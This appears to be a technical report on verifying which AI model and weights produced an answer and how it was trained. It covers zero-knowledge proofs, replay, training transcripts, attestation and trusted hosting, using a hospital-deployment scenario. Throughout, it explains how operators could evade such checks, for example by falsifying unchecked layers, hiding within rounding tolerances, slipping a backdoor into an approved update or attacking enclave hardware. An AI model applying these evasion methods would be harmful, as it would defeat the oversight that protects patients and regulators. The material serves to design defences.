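Here the *G*s and *U* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and *r* is the random number. Since *r* is equally likely to take any value, *B* is equally likely to be any point on the curve, whatever the activations are. Wang also shows that a program without the weights could produce fake proofs that nobody could feasibly tell from real ones if it could choose the verifier's random challenges itself. A real operator can't choose the challenges. But because such fakes can be made without the weights, a genuine proof can't help anyone work out the weights.

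NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs, so that the committed output of one layer is the input to the next. Several machines can therefore work on the proofs at once. Each layer has two main parts, each with its own proof of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes.

Proving is slow. On one ordinary processor, proving the simpler part of a layer took 6.3 seconds, or 43 including one-time preparation. Proving a complete layer took 94 seconds at a width of 128, meaning the model represents each token with 128 numbers. This was the largest complete layer Wang measured, because a width of 256 needed more than the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. Wang projects that proving all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights and a width of 768, would take about 14 minutes in sequence on one graphics chip, or two minutes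 on 12 chips. The hospital model is about 560 times larger than GPT-2 Small.

Other systems have gone much further. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving one pass through a 13-billion-weight model takes nearly 15 minutes, but the best system for proving whole answers handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. At that speed, proving a 300-token summary would take about two to three and a half minutes. Proving 10,000 summaries a day would occupy 12 to 24 machines, and perhaps more for a model as large as the hospitals'.

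*Sable* (2026), published in November, proves the output of a 32-billion-weight model on one graphics chip and reproduces the served calculation bit for bit. Many other systems prove a version with simplified arithmetic. With those systems, the hospitals would have to receive the simplified version's answers. One *Sable* proof for a 4,000-token sequence took 92 seconds, after 24 minutes of one-time preparation. Its developers haven't yet built the part that hides the weights.

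As a compromise, the operator can commit to the whole calculation but prove only part of it, which takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for randomly chosen layers in models with up to 70 billion weights. The unchecked part of a trace can still contain false calculations, a limitation noted in the paper. If the hospital company falsified one layer out of 80 and the verifier had it prove eight chosen at random, the verifier would have a one in ten chance of choosing the false one.

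### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods for an operator that runs the approved model alongside another one.

| Method | Who sees the weights | Cost of checking an answer | Can the operator use the approved model to disguise a different answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed | The verifier needs all of them | Nothing for the operator; one pass through the model for the verifier | No, except for small changes within the tolerance for rounding |
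| Replay of activations only | The verifier needs all of them | A few bytes per token, plus one pass for the verifier | Yes, by running the approved model over the other model's text |
| Random path through a trace | Each check reveals some of them | 5.8 milliseconds to commit and 3.4 megabytes of evidence for a 7-billion-weight model | Possibly, by falsifying a few values in the trace |
| Record of features | The verifier needs none, but whoever builds the library must run the model | At most 2.1% extra computing in large batches | Yes, but it must pay to run both |
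| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the operator | Seconds to minutes of proving | No, if the proof covers the choice of words |

The last row has a condition because NanoZK proves the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, but not that the software chose among them fairly. The hospital company could prove the correct scores for "twice" and "once" and then send whichever word it preferred, so the verifier must also check the choice against a seed that the company did not pick.

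Every method that checks only a sample of answers is open to filtering unless the company sends each answer, and any commitment that goes with it, before learning whether the verifier will check that answer.

For the hospitals, replay is the most practical choice today if the company will let a government laboratory hold its weights. It adds no work for the company per answer, and it could cover a random sample of real traffic. Zero-knowledge proofs suit a company that refuses to share its weights with anyone, or a few decisions important enough to justify minutes of computing. The trace methods need little computing and work well against a company trying to save money, but they offer little protection against one willing to spend money to deceive.

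### What a perfect proof leaves open

*Seal, Then Sample* states that "a commitment does not establish quality". If the approved weights already contained a backdoor that favoured one supplier's drugs, the company could honestly prove that each biased recommendation came from those weights.

The operator can also hide something in the input, which includes the system prompt and any retrieved documents as well as the doctor's question. NanoZK lets the operator keep this input secret and show an auditor only a commitment to it. The company could add "prefer this supplier where reasonable" to the secret part, and the proof would still be valid because the approved weights did produce that answer from that input. Replay is better at exposing such a change if the verifier supplies the approved prompt, because the altered instructions would make the answers diverge, as older prompts probably did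 at Cerebras and DeepInfra.

A company that wants to keep its prompt private could commit to it in advance, as Song proposes, and prove that each input began with it. This would show that the prompt had not changed, but somebody would still have to read it once to know that it was harmless. Retrieved documents are harder to handle because they differ from one question to the next. A filter that edits the answer afterwards also falls outside the proof unless the company includes it.

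A proof covers only the answer it accompanies. The company could include proofs with its answers to 39 hospitals but not the fortieth, or offer an "urgent" service that skipped the proof to save time. The hospitals could prevent this by using software that rejects any answer without a valid proof, provided the company doesn't write it.

Even then, the company would see every patient record, because the model has to read them. A proof that the approved model processed a record does not rule out other uses of that record. The company could send a copy to its foreign owner, or run a second model over it to look for patients of interest. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* mentions growing interest in network taps, devices that let an inspector confirm that only monitored messages enter and leave a server. Installing one requires access to the building where the server runs.

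## Verifying training and fine-tuning

A proof that an answer came from the approved weights gives no more assurance than the approval itself. Somebody trained the hospital model before the government saw it, perhaps on data the government will never see. The company will also want to update the model as new drugs come into use.

An inspector can easily detect that the weights have changed if they hold the digests of the approved files and can see every file in use, including adapters. But a different digest doesn't show whether the company has added one drug's new name or a hidden preference for one supplier. The inspector needs evidence about the training itself to learn what a change did, or what happened before anyone recorded a digest.

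### Replaying part of the training

Training repeats one small operation many times. The program takes a batch of examples and calculates the *gradient*, which measures how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.498 after one training step. Anyone with the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step, so a verifier can check one stretch of a long run without repeating the rest.

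Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check how a model was trained in *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer logs which examples went into each batch and saves the weights at intervals, and the verifier chooses which steps to rerun. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to catch unreliable workers in shared training runs. The check therefore guards only against cheats who want to spend less on computing than the real training took. A government may instead face a company that trained its model in full on data it wants to hide and will pay for a convincing false record.

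Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to catch that company too. Their developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The procedure works as follows:

1. The developer hashes the dataset and combines the result with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
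2. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. The verifier receives the transcript, recomputes the seed and runs quick tests on every segment between two checkpoints.
4. The verifier reruns a few segments, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed stops the developer from working backwards from the finished weights to a harmless dataset that seems to explain them. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and data order, so the checkpoints no longer match the altered dataset.

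The quick tests rely on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on a training text

The memorisation score is the model's error on unseen text minus its error on a training document, so errors of 3.2 and 3.0 give a score of 0.2. On average, a document's score peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then fades. If a segment shows no peak, the developer probably made up the checkpoint or skipped the data. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

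These tests can't reveal secret extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test, but rerunning a segment of training can. The verifier divides the distance between the rerun's result and the saved checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the rerun ends 0.1 units from the checkpoint, the discrepancy is 1%, which rounding might explain. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the rerun ended noticeably further from the checkpoint than reruns of honest training did.

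Their main experiments used a 124-million-weight model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and they tried the memorisation tests on models with up to 1 billion weights. They acknowledged that the method would miss small additions of data and small edits to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor.

### Choosing segments after the record is fixed

A developer who knew which segments the verifier would rerun could train those honestly and cheat in the others. *SciCheck* (2026) prevents this by having the developer publish a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each full pass through the data. A public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will check only after the root is published. The developer then keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. This saves a lot of storage, since 1,000 checkpoints of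 the hospital model would fill 140 terabytes.

Random selection works well against widespread cheating. If 10 of a run's 1,000 segments are false and the verifier reruns 100, it has about a 65% chance of picking at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 10%. An operator that wants to plant a backdoor would therefore tamper with as few segments as possible.

### Larger models and lower costs

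Rounding can make an honest rerun of training produce slightly different weights, so the check must allow a small gap. Later researchers found that a careful cheater could hide within that gap. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested three earlier kinds of check, and each failed in at least one setting. The allowed gap also tended to leave more room for cheating as the training segments grew longer. Ordinary tests of the finished model can miss this cheating too. In one experiment, an attack changed all ten answers it targeted while barely affecting the model's accuracy.

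Their own method compares gradients, because later stages of an update can shrink the traces of cheating in the weights. It also examines the whole spread of differences, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights. The researchers set the tolerance using honest runs on ten types of chip. The method caught every shortcut they tried, including skipping a tenth of each batch and using less precise arithmetic, and it blocked the targeted attack. To measure the added computing, they trained about 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights and had a five-member committee rerun 5% of the work, which increased total computing by 14.3%.

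Su and colleagues also require the trainer to post a deposit, which it loses if the committee catches it cheating. Suppose a hidden change is worth $5 million to the hospital company, the training contract pays $1 million, and the committee has a 40% chance of catching the change. If we ignore false alarms and any savings from cheating, the deposit must exceed $6.5 million to make honesty the better choice. A foreign government might value the change at more than the company could afford to deposit.

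In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) checked the initial training of language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. After every update, their system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers to produce a much smaller fingerprint. It hashes the fingerprint together with the data and adds the result to a signed chain of records. If someone swaps the weights between two updates, the fingerprints on either side won't match. The system also replays a random 1% of the updates. For the 2-billion-weight model, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

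In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to affect the model meaningfully, but those attacks were spread evenly over the training run. If only one update were false, replaying 1% of the updates would have a 1% chance of including it. The fast version also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter this program. That is reasonable for most researchers entering a public leaderboard, one of the system's intended uses, but risky if the trainer is a hostile state.

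Exact replay would remove the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieves it by storing rounding decisions for the auditor to follow, but the trainer must trust the auditor with the weights. *Verde* (2025) has several providers run the same training with software that gives identical results on different chips, and a referee settles any disagreement. This takes at least two but less than ten times the computing of a single run, and at least one provider must be honest.

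### Proving training without revealing it

A company that refuses to show anyone its data or weights could offer a zero-knowledge proof instead. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first such proof for deep-learning training. Proving training is much harder than proving a single answer, because each training step computes an answer, calculates the gradients and updates the weights, and depends on the step before it. The Kaizen system took about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image-recognition network that is small by current standards.

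Adapter training is easier to verify because most of the weights stay fixed. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single steps of adapter training on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step used one example, and its proof took 122 to 249 seconds to generate and less than four seconds to check. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it.

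At 249 seconds per record, proving an update trained on 10,000 patient records would take one chip about 29 days, while the training itself would take about 40 minutes. The hospital model is five times larger than the largest model in that experiment. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, and its proofs show that the adapter was trained on an approved dataset and that the training followed a policy on how that data may be used.

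Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove the whole training of a large language model, so in *zkLLMPoT* they propose proving the trained model's score on a test instead. The auditor chooses what to measure, the company commits to its weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test questions. The company then proves the score that the committed weights achieve. For a model with 13 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The same method can show that a new version scores better than an old one, but not which data produced the improvement. A model with a rare backdoor could also still get a high average score.

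The table compares these methods. The costs measure different things, so they don't give a ranking.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the verifier must see or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests, Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any reruns | Sees the data, code and checkpoints |
| Gradient comparison, Su and colleagues | 4 billion weights, with 25 million trained in the cost test | 14.3% more computing | Sees the data and selected checkpoints; trusts most of the committee |
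| Signed chain of records, Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | Trusts a program on the trainer's machine |
| Proof of adapter training, Liao and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes per example | Sees neither the data nor the weights |
| Proof of a test score, Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per 512-token test | Sees the score but not the weights |

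### What happened before the first commitment

A transcript covers only the training that follows its starting point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a developer could train a model on private data first and on an approved dataset afterwards. A verifier who reran the second stage would find that every step matched the transcript, but the finished model could still contain what it learned from the private data.

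The verifier can rule out undisclosed training before the transcript begins if the transcript starts from random weights that the seed determines. If it starts from an existing model, that model needs its own transcript, and so on back to random weights. If the developer didn't keep the checkpoints and the order of the data, nobody can honestly reconstruct the transcript later.

Most developers of open-weight models publish far less than this. *What Carries Forward* (2026) examined the documentation of 41 language model releases. Of the 27 that were open-weight but not fully open-source, none gave access to the training code or enough information to reproduce the data. All 14 open-source releases did both, so this much openness is possible. But a hospital company that builds on a typical open-weight model can't supply the missing history. The government would have to accept the original weights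 based on other tests, and use transcripts only for later changes.

### Why fine-tuning is harder to police

The initial training of a large model is difficult to hide because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but fine-tuning can take a few chips and an afternoon. An update that uses 10 million tokens needs roughly a millionth of the computing of an initial training run that used 10 trillion.

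The result can also be tiny. The usual kind of adapter leaves a large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

adjusted weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.2% as many. Adjustments to one such table in each of 80 layers would take up about 21 megabytes, small enough to send by email.

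*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes rules that require a company to run certain work from rules that forbid certain work. An inspector can check that the hospital company ran a declared update by examining that update alone, but checking that it never trained another adapter would require accounting for every chip the company could have used, including rented ones abroad. Such accounting may be feasible for training runs that fill a data centre, but not for one that fits on a single server.

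The government would do better to change the agreement so that it forbids the company to serve an undeclared adapter, rather than to train one. The company could then experiment freely, and the inspector would only have to check that the files used to produce the doctors' answers are on the approved list.

A list still has to allow for updates. If the company changes its adapter every month for good medical reasons, a new digest is not suspicious in itself, and a hostile change can be included in an ordinary release.

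### The hospital's monthly update

Suppose the company asks to install a new adapter, trained on 10,000 summaries that doctors corrected during the past month. The government's laboratory already holds the approved base weights. It should ask for the adapter, the 10,000 records, the training code and settings, the random seed, and the company's reason for the update.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so secret fine-tuning is hard to prevent, but a declared update is easy to repeat. The laboratory can rerun the whole update in hours and compare the result with the company's adapter. This avoids the main weakness of sampling segments, which can miss a change confined to one segment. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* recommends separating the steps that should give identical results every time, such as preparing the data and compressing the weights. The laboratory can check those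 steps by digest and allow for rounding only in the training step.

Having the laboratory train the adapter itself and send it to the company would be safer still. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that works this way. Engineers submit a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the training and signs a record of the result. The current version handles only simpler models for tables and images. For the hospital update, the company could not alter the training under this arrangement, but it would still choose the data.

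The hospitals can help check that choice because they hold the original records. If each hospital sends the laboratory a digest of every correction its doctors make, the company can't invent or edit records without creating a mismatch. It could still select only the genuine corrections that favour one supplier, so the agreement could require it to use every correction, or a random sample drawn with a seed that the laboratory publishes after it receives the digests. An AI reviewer could also read all 10,000 records, which is far easier than reading the billions of words used to train the original model.

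The laboratory should then test the new adapter on patient cases the company hasn't seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) warns that a certificate based on test data the company knows in advance is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new cases. The laboratory should compare the two versions on behaviour a hostile owner might want to change, such as how often the model recommends each supplier's drugs. Detecting a one-percentage-point shift takes about 39,000 answers from each version, 25 times as many as a five-point shift. The laboratory can easily generate these because it holds both versions.

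Comparing each update only with the previous month's would let small changes accumulate. If the laboratory tolerates a one-point rise every month, the total could reach 12 points in a year without any update failing the test. The laboratory should also compare each new adapter with the version the government first approved, and have the company train each one from the original base weights instead of building on the previous adapter.

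If the company won't let the laboratory hold its weights, the remaining options are worse. Proving every training step would take about a month, the full time between updates, unless the company used many chips. Proving a test score is practical, but it wouldn't show what data the company used. For a system that suggests doses, the government has good reason to insist on the rerun. In an emergency, such as a dangerous error in the latest adapter, the company could return to an earlier approved version without waiting for a new review.

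### Retraining a recommendation algorithm

A training transcript could help verify that the TikTok joint venture kept its promise to retrain its recommendation algorithm on American users' data. But if the joint venture started from ByteDance's weights instead of random ones, the transcript would cover only the retraining, not what the algorithm had already learned.

A recommendation algorithm may also learn continuously from what people watch. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply directly to such training, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. They suggest a version for data that arrives in large batches. The developer makes a new seed from each batch before training on it. The joint venture could do this once a day and let an outside auditor rerun a few days chosen at random. None of the experiments above used a recommendation algorithm, so someone would first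 have to measure how much honest reruns differ.

Even an algorithm trained from random weights, with a complete transcript, could pick up the old algorithm's biases from its training data. Records of what Americans watched depend on what the old algorithm showed them. If it rarely showed videos critical of the Chinese government, the records would contain few views of such videos, and a new algorithm trained on those records might learn to rank such videos low as well. The joint venture could reduce this effect by showing some users randomly chosen videos and training on their reactions. It could keep a promise to use "American data" without doing this, but a transcript would let an auditor check how much of the training data came from those random choices.

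## Secure hardware and hosting by a third party

If an inspector asks the hospital company's server which model it has loaded, the company's software writes the reply. With *remote attestation*, the chip signs the reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, so the company cannot easily forge it. Attestation usually comes with *confidential computing*, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that other software on the machine cannot read it or secretly change it. The model still runs at nearly its normal speed, whereas a zero-knowledge proof is slower but needs no trusted chip.

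### How attestation works

In AMD's version, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe in detail, a small security processor on the main chip starts before everything else and guards the keys. The details differ between manufacturers, but a hospital service could work as follows:

1. The company loads a software image containing the operating system and the program that runs the model. The security processor hashes the image. The resulting digest is called the *measurement*.
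2. The software starts in encrypted memory and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only this software holds the private key that decrypts it.
3. The software hashes the weights, any adapter and the system prompt, and stops if a digest is not on the approved list.
4. A hospital's computer sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number, the public key and the digests. The random number shows that the report is new.
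5. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the measurement and digests with the approved values.
6. If everything matches, the hospital's computer encrypts the patient record with the public key and sends it.

The chip measures only the software image. The hospital can trust the digest of the weights because the government has approved the program that calculated it.

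The last step keeps the company from attesting one machine and serving doctors from another, because the second machine could not decrypt the record. It also applies to every request, so the company gains nothing by recognising audit questions.

This arrangement ties the weights to most of the deployment stack, because the measured image includes the filters, the sampling rule and the software that runs the model. An edit to one line of the system prompt, like the edits xAI disclosed for Grok, would produce an unapproved digest, and the hospitals' computers would refuse to connect. The image can also include the program that retrieves documents, and the software can add the documents' digests to a signed record of each answer.

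Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", so a chip will accurately report the measurement of an image that contains a backdoor. The government therefore has to inspect the source code and build the image itself. This requires reproducible builds, which Huawei took years to produce.

*Is private inference real yet?*, a comparison of attested AI services, found in May 2026 that all the Phala models offered by the provider RedPill started from development images that gave the operator a remote login. The login was part of the measured software, so a customer could verify the attestation correctly and still be using a machine that the operator could log in to.

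### Attesting an audit

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tools to link a test result to the model that people later use. The method suits a company that won't reveal its weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test questions. Both encrypt their files for a protected machine, which runs the test. The machine then signs a record of the score and the digests of the model, test program and questions, and publishes it in a public log.

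A second protected machine serves the users. It fetches the record from the log and loads a model only if its digest matches the one in the record. For each answer, it can sign a statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the score. A hospital could use such a statement years later to show which model had recommended a dose.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using an 8-billion-weight Llama model compressed to 4 bits, and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The prototype could not use a graphics chip, and this made it very slow:

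| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected machine, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Unprotected machine, ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Unprotected machine, graphics chip, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The protection itself reduced speed by only about 10%, though it needed a larger, more expensive machine. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token patient summary would take nearly three minutes. Compression and a shorter context also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected graphics chips to reduce the overhead greatly.

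### The cost on current AI chips

NVIDIA's recent AI chips have their own signing keys and can join the protected area of an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the signed reports from both kinds of chip with reference values, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The model's owner can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until this check succeeds. The check normally happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual answers.

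NVIDIA measured the slowdown on a model with 397 billion weights, more than five times as many as the hospital model has. Confidential computing reduced the number of tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on how long the questions were and how many requests the server handled at once.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found performance losses of about 1% to 3% in well-configured systems. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared each setup with and without protection on the same machine. One of their single-chip setups ran a compressed 72-billion-weight model, about the size of the hospitals' model. They report losses below 1% for a single chip with patched software, but losses could be 30% to 40% with standard software.

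Protection mainly slows communication between chips, while the calculation itself runs at full speed. The main processor sends the graphics chip a stream of short commands, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a simulation that sent 181 separate commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, each step took only 4% longer.

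Protected training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower, so the company could also run its monthly fine-tuning this way and obtain a signed record of the data and program it used. Neither benchmark tested whether the protection resists an attacker.

The same hardware could also hide patient records from the company, which replay and zero-knowledge proofs don't do. Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, lets a server calculate on data it can't read, but it is slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second, and at that speed a patient summary would take 25 minutes.

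### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run Private Cloud Compute, a large attested AI service, since 2024. An iPhone can send it requests that need a model too large to run on the phone. In its description of the service, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says the servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging and delete a user's data after answering.

Before sending anything, the phone checks that the server's measurement appears in a public log of software versions. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. To run special software for one user, Apple would have to publish that software's measurement or make the phone skip the check. Researchers can download each version and compare it with the log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging it. A harmful version could therefore process requests for that long before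 outsiders could examine it.

The design also makes it hard to treat one user differently from the others. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that proves the user is entitled to the service without identifying them. The hospital company could use a similar relay so that its servers could not tell which of the 40 hospitals had sent a record. The text of the record might still identify the hospital, so the relay would not protect against a model trained to react to a hospital's name.

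In the original version, Apple designs the chips, writes the software, approves it and runs the data centres. This protects users well against intruders and rogue employees, but they have to trust Apple's account of its own hardware. The version Apple announced in June 2026 divides these roles. It runs in Google's data centres on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, and Google's own security chip checks how each machine starts. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. One dishonest manufacturer therefore could not deceive the phone alone. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

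Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. For the hospital service, the government's laboratory should make that decision, because the company is the untrusted party.

### Other services in 2026

Companies that sell AI to businesses are also adopting confidential computing. The Canadian developer Cohere added it to its Model Vault service in September 2026, promising that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Until then, customers can confirm that the software hasn't changed but cannot fully examine what it does.

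Many customers do not check the attestation themselves. NEAR AI (2026), which sells hosting on secure hardware, says that in most deployments the operator verifies its own attestation. It has added Intel's verification service as an outside check.

Anthropic describes a design in which a separate server holds the decryption keys and determines which machines are trusted. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties approve the software and run their own key servers. A government could use such a server to withhold keys from any machine running unapproved software.

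Google's Private AI Compute uses the company's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing it, 15 of them on the public report. A hundred person-days equals two and a half days of work by the 40 staff of the Huawei inspection centre. According to The Hacker News (2025), the reviewers still found a timing weakness that could reveal users' identities under certain conditions, and Google rated it as low risk.

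### Who has the machine

Confidential computing protects a program from other software on the same machine. Protecting it from someone who can open the machine is much harder, and researchers with physical access have defeated current protections.

The chip makers had never promised protection against physical attacks. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD designed its protections against the company that runs the software on a server, but assumed that the company housing the server, which is usually the same one, would not attack the hardware. In October 2025, the Intel notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that Intel's protections do not cover such attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no fix for the same reason. That December, however, AMD released updates against a different physical attack that it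 also considered out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

Apple plans for attackers who gain physical access to its servers. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects when the server is opened, and inspects the server again when it arrives at the data centre. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple assumes that someone may still break into a few servers, so it spreads requests across its servers to prevent an attacker from choosing whose data the compromised ones receive.

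If the hospital company keeps the servers on its own premises, the chip makers' assumption fails for the party the government wants to check. The company's engineers could work on a server for months unobserved. A foreign state could supply the equipment and expertise, and the hospitals might still receive reports that look valid. Attestation at such a site is still useful against careless updates, intruders and ordinary cost-cutting.

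The attestation report does not reveal where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the verifier match the chip's report with a second statement, signed by the cloud provider's own hardware. The hospitals could then reject a chip that is genuine but sits in the company's basement. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it guards.

Timing can provide a separate check. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

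maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip signs a fresh random number and its reply returns in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Delays can only make it seem farther away. Timing could confirm that a server was near Chicago, but not whose building it was in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this timing method as novel, and video inspection of data centres as relatively established but more intrusive.

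### What a trusted host adds

If a data localization rule only required servers to be in the United States, the hospital company could build its own American data centre, where its engineers would have the same physical access to the machines as before. A stronger rule would require an independent American firm to own the building and the machines, somewhat as Oracle hosted TikTok.

The hosting firm's guards would keep the company's staff away from the hardware. The company could still supply software, which the host could not choose despite having physical access to the machines. To get around the chip's protection, the company would need help from someone at the host, which would cost more and create another witness. This works well only if the host is financially independent of the company.

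Using an American host adds legal protection, because an American court can order the host to preserve records or admit inspectors even if the foreign owner objects. Jurisdiction also matters because confidential computing cannot keep a service running if whoever controls the machine switches it off. If the foreign owner ordered a shutdown, the host could run the escrowed copy of the weights.

The host also controls the cables that leave the building, so it can see where data goes and how much leaves, even when the traffic is encrypted. It could allow connections only to the 40 hospitals and a few approved services, which would prevent the server from sending records directly to the owner.

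Limiting the volume of outgoing data protects the weights well. A day's 10,000 summaries, at 300 tokens each, contain about 12 megabytes of text. If the host allowed twice that amount each day, smuggling out the 140-gigabyte weight file in the spare 12 megabytes would take about 32 years. The limit protects patient records much less, because a copy of the day's summaries would fit within the spare allowance. The list of permitted destinations is the more important control for records.

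### The content of an approved update

Neither the chip nor the host can check whether an approved update is harmless. If next month's adapter slightly favours one supplier's drugs but passes the government's tests, the chip will report an approved digest and doctors will receive biased advice.

The hardware can ensure only that the review happens before the update reaches doctors. The hospitals' computers could accept a version only if both the company and the government's laboratory had signed it, so that neither could change the model alone. NEAR AI's existing service comes close to this. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that NEAR AI announces each new software version on a public blockchain, and a compatible program on the customer's side refuses to connect until someone has reviewed the change.

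Such a rule also delays urgent security repairs. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on private AI infrastructure at OpenAI, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges of these systems. The laboratory could approve a small repair to the serving software within hours by comparing the old and new source code, while giving new weights or a new adapter a full examination. The laboratory should also remove a version from the approved list when it finds a flaw in it. Otherwise, the company could reinstall that version, and attestation would still succeed.

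### Designs for rival states

The hospital plan works because the American government can choose a host and a chip maker it trusts. The United States and China would struggle to agree on either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers how states like these might check each other's large AI projects, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates how ready some of the methods are. The table combines their assessments.

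| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records signed by AI chips | Which model and data produced a result | A limited version exists | A state may distrust the chip's designer or factory |
| Network taps between servers | Whether traffic fits the work a state has declared | Devices and analysis need development | A tap could hide tools for spying or sabotage |
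| Sensors for power use and heat | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Important technical problems remain | The readings are indirect, and someone must also check the declared work |
| Visits to data centres | What equipment is there | Inspectors could start now | Visits take many people and are not continuous |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Whether insiders know of a breach | Needs little preparation | A state may involve only a few loyal people |

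RAND expects that states could get around the first three methods until researchers make substantial progress. Signed records would give the clearest view of a chip's work, but today's AI chips are a weak basis for them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind. A hardware flaw usually lasts as long as the chip, and RAND estimates that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

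Separate monitoring devices avoid some of that cost. RAND suggests that the states agree on one simple, public design and that each take random samples apart to look for hidden functions, so that both sides can accept the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. Watching one link is simpler than monitoring thousands of chips, but it works only if inspectors are sure there is no second link. The proposal is a schematic design, and nobody has yet shown that such a device would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

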